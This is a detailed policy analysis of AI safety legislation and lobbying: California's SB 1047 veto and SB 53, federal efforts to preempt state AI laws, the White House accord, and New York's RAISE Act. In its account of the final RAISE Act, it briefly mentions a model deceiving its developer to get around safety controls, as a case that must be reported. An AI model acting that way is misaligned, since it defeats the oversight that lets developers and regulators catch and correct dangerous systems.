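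Anthropic's first letter, of 23 July, went to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill in its current form but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state penalise a company for inadequate precautions before any catastrophe had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had spent months drafting its own safety policy and found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product, so it thought a state agency with less experience could easily impose the wrong tests.

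Anthropic proposed that developers publish a safety protocol of their own design. Under this proposal, the state could act before a catastrophe only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer with a poor protocol would be more likely to be liable. Anthropic also asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division, remove references to perjury, and allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for incident reports. It suggested that courts order a developer to destroy all but a few highly secured copies of a model instead of deleting it entirely.

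This proposal would have considerably narrowed the state's power to stop a model. The attorney general could still have acted against an imminent catastrophe, but if a company followed a weak protocol and the danger was serious but not imminent, the state would have had to wait. Anthropic would reply that the threat of liability gives a company good reason to write a strong protocol. That incentive is weaker for catastrophes so large that the company could not pay for the damage.

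Legislators adopted many of the requests in mid-August. They removed the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and a section on uniform pricing, and they told courts to consider the quality of a company's protocol. They kept the 72-hour deadline, the rules for computing clusters and pre-harm injunctions. Several of these changes closely follow Anthropic's letter, which makes this the clearest case in the campaign of a company's lobbying changing the bill's text.

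### Claims about jail, start-ups and open models

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which managed investments in nearly 100 AI developers, opposed the bill on other grounds. Wiener wrote to the firm on 1 July to dispute its public statements. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August, defending the claim that start-ups and their founders could face criminal liability.

The claim that developers could go to jail for building AI had a narrow basis in the bill, which then required a senior officer to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury. An officer who knowingly lied could have committed a crime, but a developer would not have committed one merely because a criminal misused its model. The firm accepted that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that estimates of risk are so uncertain that honest officers would still worry. This was a fair complaint about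 the drafting, but much weaker than the original claim. The complaint was also out of date within two weeks. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* of the August version lists no criminal penalties.

The firm found a real gap in the bill's treatment of start-ups but exaggerated it. The June text exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, but its threshold for fine-tuned models counted only computing operations, with no minimum cost. A small company might eventually have crossed that threshold as computing became cheaper. Legislators fixed this by adding the $10 million minimum. The firm also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. But the June summary already limited the term "developer" to those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with a large amount of computing power, so a start-up that made small changes to someone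 else's model would have had no duties as a developer.

The dispute over open-weight models was about the meaning of "full shutdown". Andreessen Horowitz argued that the shutdown duty applied to every covered model, including copies the developer no longer controlled, which would have made it impossible to meet for a model anyone could download. The June text did omit the words "controlled by a developer" from the line about covered models, but it classed unmodified copies as "derivatives", which counted only if the developer controlled them. The committee therefore read the bill more accurately when it assured open-source programmers that their downloads would contain no kill switch. The August text removed any doubt by adding the missing words.

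Even so, the final bill would have been harder on open-weight developers than on companies that keep their models on their own servers. A developer would have had to test whether other people could make its model dangerous by modifying it, and could not have released the model if the resulting risk was unreasonable. A company such as Meta cannot recall an open-weight model, so it would have needed stronger evidence of safety before release than a company that could switch its model off. Critics could fairly call this requirement a burden on open models, but it was also one of the bill's main benefits.

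In the letter, the firm also warned that businesses could suddenly lose a model they relied on if the attorney general had it shut down. Every halt order carries that risk, and the bill only partly addressed it by requiring developers to consider critical infrastructure. The firm added that shutdown systems would give hackers a way in. But the bill did not prescribe any particular system, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off.

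In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz implicitly threatened litigation. The firm argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening interstate commerce, and predicted "obvious constitutional challenges". Whether or not those challenges would have succeeded, an attorney general would have had to expect a long court fight over the first injunction.

### Members of Congress and the final weeks

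Several of the most influential opponents in August were Democrats, as were Wiener and Newsom. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener early in the month that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. On 15 August, she and other members of California's delegation wrote to Newsom. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also publicly opposed the bill. According to OpenAI's letter a few days later, Pelosi and the other members had taken the rare step of urging Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its current form.

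In a letter on 19 August, members of Congress who opposed the bill thanked legislators for the amendments but told the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, that "substantial problems" remained with the way the bill was built (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Their opposition probably made the bill politically harder to sign than a company's letter could. A governor who signs a bill over the objections of AI companies can present himself as standing up to them, which is harder when the objections come from a former House speaker from his own party.

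OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters about the bill on 21 August, but they took different positions. OpenAI (2024) opposed it mainly because it was a state bill. It argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, that federal agencies have more expertise, and that different state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers away. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI objected to giving state bodies responsibility for these risks but named no safety duty that it could not meet.

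The federal measures that OpenAI praised would not have replaced the power to stop a dangerous release, which it opposed in the state bill. Those measures were President Biden's executive order on AI (revoked by President Trump in January 2025), voluntary commitments by companies, and bills to support the US AI Safety Institute, research and education. OpenAI did not ask for a federal official who could stop a release. There is a good case for national rules on national risks, and Congress could have included such a power in them. But without a federal law, blocking the state bill meant that neither level of government would get the power soon.

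Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a different view in his letter to Newsom that day. He wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain. The company expected the cost of complying to be manageable and doubted that Congress would act in time. Anthropic was the leading developer most favourable to the bill, but it still disliked the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred. It called this power, the bill's most direct route to a halt, "a vector for overreach".

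According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), opponents included Google, Meta and OpenAI, who feared that the bill might hamper innovation, and cautious supporters included Anthropic and Elon Musk. The bill could also have covered Musk's own AI company, xAI. On 22 August, the US Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that its requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

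Some current and former employees disagreed with the companies. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers had criticised the company's opposition in a letter. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI developers signed a public letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. The signatories had direct knowledge of how the companies worked, and those still employed there had little to gain by contradicting their managers. But they were a small, self-selected share of the industry's staff, so the letter does not show what most employees thought.

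The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. The vote was 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Wiener's office announced totals of 49–15 and 29–9, perhaps because some members changed or added their votes afterwards. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine since May, although legislators had removed much of what companies disliked. The campaign may well have changed those votes, but so may the general attention the bill had attracted.

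### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom could sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without his signature, but he could not amend it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, his explanation to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to cover. He argued that looking only at size and cost could give people a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting.

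Parts of Newsom's veto message resemble what the lobbyists had written. He opened by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. Like the US Chamber of Commerce, he pointed to federal work already under way. His complaint that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing is close to the argument that regulation was premature.

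On other points, Newsom contradicted the bill's opponents. Andreessen Horowitz had objected that the size threshold would soon catch too many companies, whereas Newsom worried that it would miss dangerous models. OpenAI had mainly argued that states should leave these risks to the federal government, but Newsom wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. In his explanation, he did not mention perjury, open-weight models, the shutdown duty or the attorney general's injunctions.

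The bill's text only partly supports Newsom's reasons for the veto. The bill would have missed a dangerous model that cost $50 million to train, and the state agency could not have lowered the $100 million minimum. But lawmakers could have extended the law to more models later, so this gap was a better reason to write a second bill than to reject the first. His complaint about basic functions overlooked that the same general-purpose model can draft a shopping list for one user and help another attack a power grid. Regulating only high-risk uses does little to stop the second user, who will not disclose his purpose. After the veto, Wiener complained that Newsom's criticisms included the bill not going far enough, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

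There are several possible explanations for the veto besides company lobbying. Newsom may have believed the reasons he gave in his veto message. Any governor of California also has a reason to protect an industry that brings the state jobs and tax revenue. Senior members of his party had publicly asked him for a veto. He did not oppose all AI regulation, since he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, although he described those as dealing with specific, known risks. The bill had also attracted a great deal of opposition by the time it reached him. In an August letter, written before the veto, Anthropic attributed this opposition partly to the bill's supporters, who in its view had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

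The lobbying probably contributed to the veto, at least by recruiting or encouraging opponents whose views mattered to Newsom, but the letters and the veto message don't show how much. Because of the veto, California's attorney general did not gain an explicit power to seek a court order blocking the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

### SB 53 and OpenAI's subpoenas

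After the veto, Newsom asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts to advise the state on rules for advanced AI. Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which drew on their work. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and the idea of a written safety plan. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

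SB 53 omits the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a model. It does not require developers to be able to fully shut down a model, ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, or require outside audits. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law's enforcement section does not provide for an injunction against the developer. The attorney general could try to get one under California's general law on unfair business practices, which would be easier if a company had broken its own published plan than if it had followed a weak one. SB 53 can still indirectly help officials halt a model, because an incident report might give them evidence they would otherwise lack.

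SB 53 is much closer to Anthropic's proposal of July 2024 than to SB 1047. Companies design their own safety plans, the state punishes them for breaking or misrepresenting those plans, and they have 15 days to report safety incidents, as Anthropic had requested. SB 53 omits Anthropic's proposal to make companies with poor plans more likely to be liable after a catastrophe. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, while trade groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. OpenAI did not formally oppose it, but asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had joined certain federal or European safety arrangements.

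While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from nonprofits that had criticised the company. One was Encode, formerly Encode Justice, which had sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home that August. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees, and he accused the company of using its lawsuit with Musk to intimidate critics. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, received similar demands. At least seven nonprofits reported subpoenas from OpenAI that year.

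Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who had also signed its letter against SB 1047, gave a different explanation. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to change its corporate structure, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his side. Kwon argued that OpenAI was entitled to find out who was funding the groups involved and whether they were coordinating with Musk, a competitor. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

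This explanation fits the questions to Encode about Musk and money. It is a weaker justification for requests about SB 53, a bill with no obvious connection to OpenAI's corporate structure, or for demands to groups that had taken no part in the lawsuit, though OpenAI might have hoped that the requested messages would reveal a hidden funder. SB 53 became law anyway, but answering a subpoena takes lawyers and weeks of work, which is a far heavier burden for a nonprofit with a handful of staff than for a company of OpenAI's size.

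## The attempts to bar US states from regulating AI

While California's legislators were working on SB 53 in 2025, technology companies and their allies in Washington tried to stop every state from regulating AI. They asked Congress for preemption, a federal law that would override the states' own. The Senate rejected preemption in July 2025, and congressional leaders left it out of the annual defence bill that December. President Trump then pursued it by executive order. In 2026, a White House plan for legislation and a bipartisan House draft included preemption.

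In mid-2025, no state had a law in force that expressly let an official block the release of a frontier model, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. A bar on state AI regulation would therefore have affected halt orders mainly by preventing states from creating that power later.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House put a ban on state AI laws into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's main tax and spending measure, and passed the bill 215–214 on 22 May 2025. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or software that makes automated decisions for ten years. It exempted criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. A state attorney general could still have sued a chatbot company for ordinary fraud, but no state could have enforced a law requiring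 safety tests before a model's release.

The Senate needed a different version because it was using a procedure that requires only a simple majority but covers only budget matters. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to money. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, his committee's text of 5 June linked the ten-year ban to $500 million of new broadband funding. A state could in principle have refused the money and kept its laws.

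The moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also supported it.

Much of the opposition came from Trump's own party. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and a former Trump press secretary, led a letter to Congress from a majority of Republican governors, PBS reported. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also written against the ban in May. According to Axios (2025), some Republican senators thought their states already had valuable AI rules and did not want to put popular internet grants at risk.

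Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the ban would undermine state laws on children's safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. But an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a company could have made that claim about almost any law that cost it money.

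Blackburn signalled support for the deal on a Sunday and abandoned it late the next night. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (R Street Institute, *AI moratorium removed from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ in 99-1 Senate vote*). Early on 1 July, she and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The amendment passed 99–1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

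The 99–1 vote exaggerates the opposition to the provision. Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision, since Tillis cast the only vote against removing it, and many of its other supporters probably did the same once they knew they had lost. The Markup (2025) attributed the defeat to a handful of Republican dissenters, a slim Republican majority and united Democrats. With 47 Democratic votes, four Republican votes were enough to remove the provision. The industry had come much closer to winning than the margin suggests, which helps to explain why it tried again within months.

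### The case for a single national rule

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a hearing in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" how his company could comply with 50 different sets of rules. A developer usually trains one model and offers it everywhere. If two states require different safety tests, the developer has to run both or leave one state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for the whole country. Supporters of a ban on state rules also argued that conflicting rules hurt small firms most, because they have fewer lawyers, and that the resulting delays would help China.

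Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the Blackburn–Cruz compromise as an answer to a "growing patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws". Most of these were only proposals. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws that would remain in force after the vote and nearly 1,000 more pending. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described more than 1,000 bills still moving through state legislatures. Most bills never pass, but tracking them all is still a burden for a small company.

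The argument that differing state laws burden small firms is strongest against rules on everyday products. A start-up that sells hiring software in 30 states might have to write 30 different notices to job applicants. The argument is much weaker against laws on frontier models, because states can limit these to the largest companies, as California did in SB 53. Competition with China is a reason to avoid stopping models needlessly, but stopping one would set the United States back equally whether a state or the federal government ordered it.

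A better argument against state halt orders is that a judge in one state could deprive the whole country of a model. A developer might be able to block users in California alone, but if it had to delay a release there, it might well delay it everywhere. Congress could address this by giving the power to issue these orders to a federal official instead, which the 2025 moratorium did not do.

The states' defenders mostly talked about harms other than catastrophic risk. Cantwell pointed to robocalls, deepfakes and driverless cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Republican dissenters worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments, according to The Markup. Groups concerned with AI safety also opposed the ban, but catastrophic risk does not seem to have decided the vote. The industry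 could therefore win over many of these opponents with a later bill that protects state laws on children and consumers but still stops states from regulating the development of frontier models.

### The defence bill and the executive order

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding it to the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it is a convenient place for measures that might fail on their own. Trump publicly supported the attempt, but members of both parties objected, and in early December Scalise gave up on adding the language to the bill.

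Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December. In it, he:

- told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, for example as an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce;
- gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the state laws it considered onerous, and made states with such laws ineligible for part of a $42 billion broadband programme;
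- told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their own grants;
- asked the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC to look for ways to override some state rules;
- asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave alone those on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's purpose as protecting innovation from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The planned exception for child safety addressed the objection that had ended the Blackburn–Cruz deal. The order did not call for a new federal power to stop a dangerous model.

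An executive order cannot cancel a state law. A federal agency can override state law on a subject that Congress has given it authority over, but no statute clearly gives any agency authority over AI models as such. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal preemption move since that December, therefore goes too far as a general rule when it argues that no president or agency can cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The funding conditions are also open to challenge, because the Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to attach conditions to federal money.

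The order could still deter states from passing AI laws. A governor who signs one may have to pay for a long lawsuit and explain to rural voters why their broadband money is late. That makes it politically harder to create a power to halt AI, even if the state would win in court.

In October 2026, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described Colorado as the test case. Colorado's 2024 AI law aimed to prevent discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, so a ruling against it would not directly affect halt orders. The ruling could affect them indirectly if the judges held that states may not regulate AI products sold nationwide, because a company could then use the same reasoning against a law on frontier models.

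### The proposals of 2026

In March 2026 the White House published the legislative plan that the order had called for. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, summarises the plan as overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulatory body (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the plan's topics, including children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, but not catastrophic risk. Such a law would take powers over frontier models away from states without giving those powers to any federal official.

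In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more detailed draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). It would override fewer state laws, for a shorter time, and replace them with federal duties.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | New federal power to stop a model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
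| House moratorium, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 2025 | Five-year pause, with exemptions | None | Collapsed within two days |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of grants | None | Signed |
| White House plan, March 2026 | Preemption | None, and no new regulator | Not enacted |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on laws about developing models | Court orders to comply with safety and audit rules | Discussion draft |

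The draft would bar states from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. It would leave in place general state laws and state rules on what happens once a model is available. An attorney general could still use consumer-protection law against a chatbot that harms its users, but a state could not forbid a company from starting a dangerous training run, as the first version of SB 1047 would have done.

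The release of a finished model is harder to classify. The draft protects state laws on deployment, which suggests that a state could ban the release of a model that helped people make nerve agents. But the draft also defines "development" to include deciding, before deployment, whether a model is safe enough to deploy. A company would argue that the state was regulating that decision, and a judge might need months to rule on the argument. An attorney general seeking an emergency order would have a weaker case than under SB 1047, which made that power explicit.

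In exchange, the draft would create federal duties much like those in SB 53, including a requirement that large developers publish and follow a safety plan. They would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year. Violations could cost up to $1 million each, and each day would count as a new violation. The US attorney general, and any state attorney general who opted in, could seek an injunction to make a company comply.

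That injunction is the closest the draft comes to a power to order a halt. If a company's plan said it would not release a model that passed a certain test of biological weapons knowledge, a judge could probably hold the company to it. A vague plan would give the judge little to enforce. The Commerce Department could write stricter rules on risk thresholds, but its authority to do so would expire after three years.

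The auditors would have to assess whether each model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, but the draft does not expressly penalize a company for ignoring their conclusion. It sets fines for failing to hire an auditor, give it access or file reports, and has the company describe the corrective actions it has taken, "if any". Unless later regulations went further, a company could release a model that its own auditor considered too dangerous.

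Three other provisions would make a halt harder:

- The ban on state laws would begin at once, but companies would have up to a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors. For that year, neither the state rules nor the main federal ones would apply.
- If the US attorney general sued over a violation, a state attorney general's case about the same violation would have to wait. A federal official who sued half-heartedly could therefore hold up a more determined state.
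- No government could use information that companies gave to CAISI as part of its ordinary work to regulate the activity concerned. An official who learned of a danger from CAISI's tests might have to find the evidence again elsewhere.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026), but Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October.

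### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration meanwhile based the federal role in AI safety on voluntary agreements, beginning with the pre-release review in Trump's order of 2 June 2026. Newsday (2026) reported that he had postponed an earlier signing because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The final version cut the review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), which quoted Politico calling the change the industry's "latest victory" against heavier federal oversight.

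The government kept the details of the review secret, so outsiders could not easily judge how much it would achieve. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the details (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

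The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. Each company then agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

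These commitments set no deadline for the audits and do not require a company to delay or withdraw a model that an auditor finds dangerous. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The accord sets no legal penalty for breaking a promise, though other laws might in some cases. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Not having an independent auditor could count against a company under investigation, but the guidance matters little to a company that prosecutors have no other reason to investigate. The White House was considering whether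 to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even then, officials could not use the accord to halt a dangerous model unless it included a duty to hold such models back.

### Why Congress refused, and what the president could give

The campaign for preemption had money, support from the president and industry-funded super PACs, and a Republican majority in both chambers. It failed in 2025 partly because it asked members of Congress to take power from officials in their own states. A Republican senator who voted for the moratorium risked a quarrel with the governor, the state attorney general and parents' groups at home, and the bill offered no federal protection in return. Lobbying tends to work better on details that few voters notice. The moratorium passed the House as one provision of a huge bill, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia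 Republican, later said she had voted for the bill without knowing the provision was there.

Supporters of the moratorium chose the budget and defence bills because Congress had to pass them. This choice also helped opponents, because party leaders would not risk either bill for the sake of AI policy. A separate bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, which would require support from several Democrats. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic had argued against the moratorium.

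The lack of a federal replacement explains only part of the resistance. Obernolte and Trahan offered one and still met opposition, because many Democrats wanted to keep the state laws and safety advocates found the new duties too weak. A better offer might still succeed. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the change could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A Democratic majority would probably demand more in exchange for overriding the states, possibly including a real federal halt power.

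Trump's executive actions gave the industry only part of what Congress had refused. His December order threatened states with lawsuits and lost grants, but it left their laws in force and did not stop them from enacting new ones. New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, before the end of that month, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order. The voluntary review and the accord spared companies binding federal rules but did not protect them from existing federal powers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic.

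## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against Alex Bores

In June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which, like SB 1047, could have stopped the release of a dangerous model. Its sponsors were two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after the sponsors agreed to replace nearly all of its text. The new text dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. By then, Bores was running for Congress, and the super PAC Leading the Future had made him its first named target.

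### The bill that passed in June 2025

As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. They had to publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The act defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

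The bill also banned large developers from deploying any frontier model that would pose an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction against any violation, even before anyone had been hurt, and for a fine of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for a repeat violation. "Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so a judge could also have stopped a company from using an unreleased model for other internal work.

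*RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the bill, called it "centrally a transparency bill". Most of its duties did concern transparency, but the release ban could have led to a court order. As under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a judge to block the release of, for example, a model that could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban first among the bill's differences from California's SB 53 and labels it "strict liability". That label is too strong, because strict liability applies however careful a company has been, but the state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable.

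Legislators had made such a case harder to win before they passed the bill. An earlier version from the New York State Senate held a developer responsible for another person's attack if its activities made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The passed version required the attack to be foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, so a company could have argued that a terrorist attack using its model was possible but not probable. The earlier version also required yearly outside audits and protected whistleblowers. The passed version dropped both provisions, so the attorney general would have depended more on the company's own account of its tests.

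### Hochul's rewrite

A New York governor can leave a bill unsigned until the end of the year while negotiating "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature passes after she signs. In early December Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she at first treated this as her best offer, but the sponsors won back some provisions. She signed the original bill on 19 December "on the basis of this agreement", according to her approval memo, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

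On 6 January, Bores introduced the Assembly version of the agreed text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It repeals the article that the legislature had passed and replaces it with a new one.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final text of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned |
| Injunction at the attorney general's request | Yes | Not mentioned |
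| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Theft of a model's files | Report if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Report if it causes death or injury |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | No separate rule |
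| Registration with the state | None | Required before developing or operating a frontier model in New York |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The final Act therefore omits both the release ban and the clause on injunctions. *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) lists injunctions among the final law's remedies, but the law's section on violations provides only for fines. The entry may be left over from the version that passed in June. As in California, the attorney general might still get an injunction under a general business law, but probably only against a company that had broken some other rule, such as its own safety plan. The final Act would not stop a company from releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen if the company described its tests honestly and followed a weak plan.

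The registration rule bars large developers from operating a frontier model in New York without a current filing, but it gives the state little power to halt unsafe models. The filing covers addresses, owners and contacts, so a company can meet the requirement without showing that its model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Some of the changes help the state learn of a danger. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, while California allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must consider passing the reports to the attorney general. However, most reports will come only after someone has been hurt. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, which the company must report if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.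 The final text is also broader in one respect, since it drops the "probable consequence" test and lowers the threshold for catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

Because of a delay in Albany, the stricter original law may have been in force for eight days. It was due to take effect on 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In between, New York's attorney general would have had an explicit power to seek an injunction against a dangerous release. There is no sign that anyone tried to use it.

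### Who lobbied the governor

The industry first tried to persuade Hochul to veto the bill. In August 2025 the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress also asked her to veto it. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

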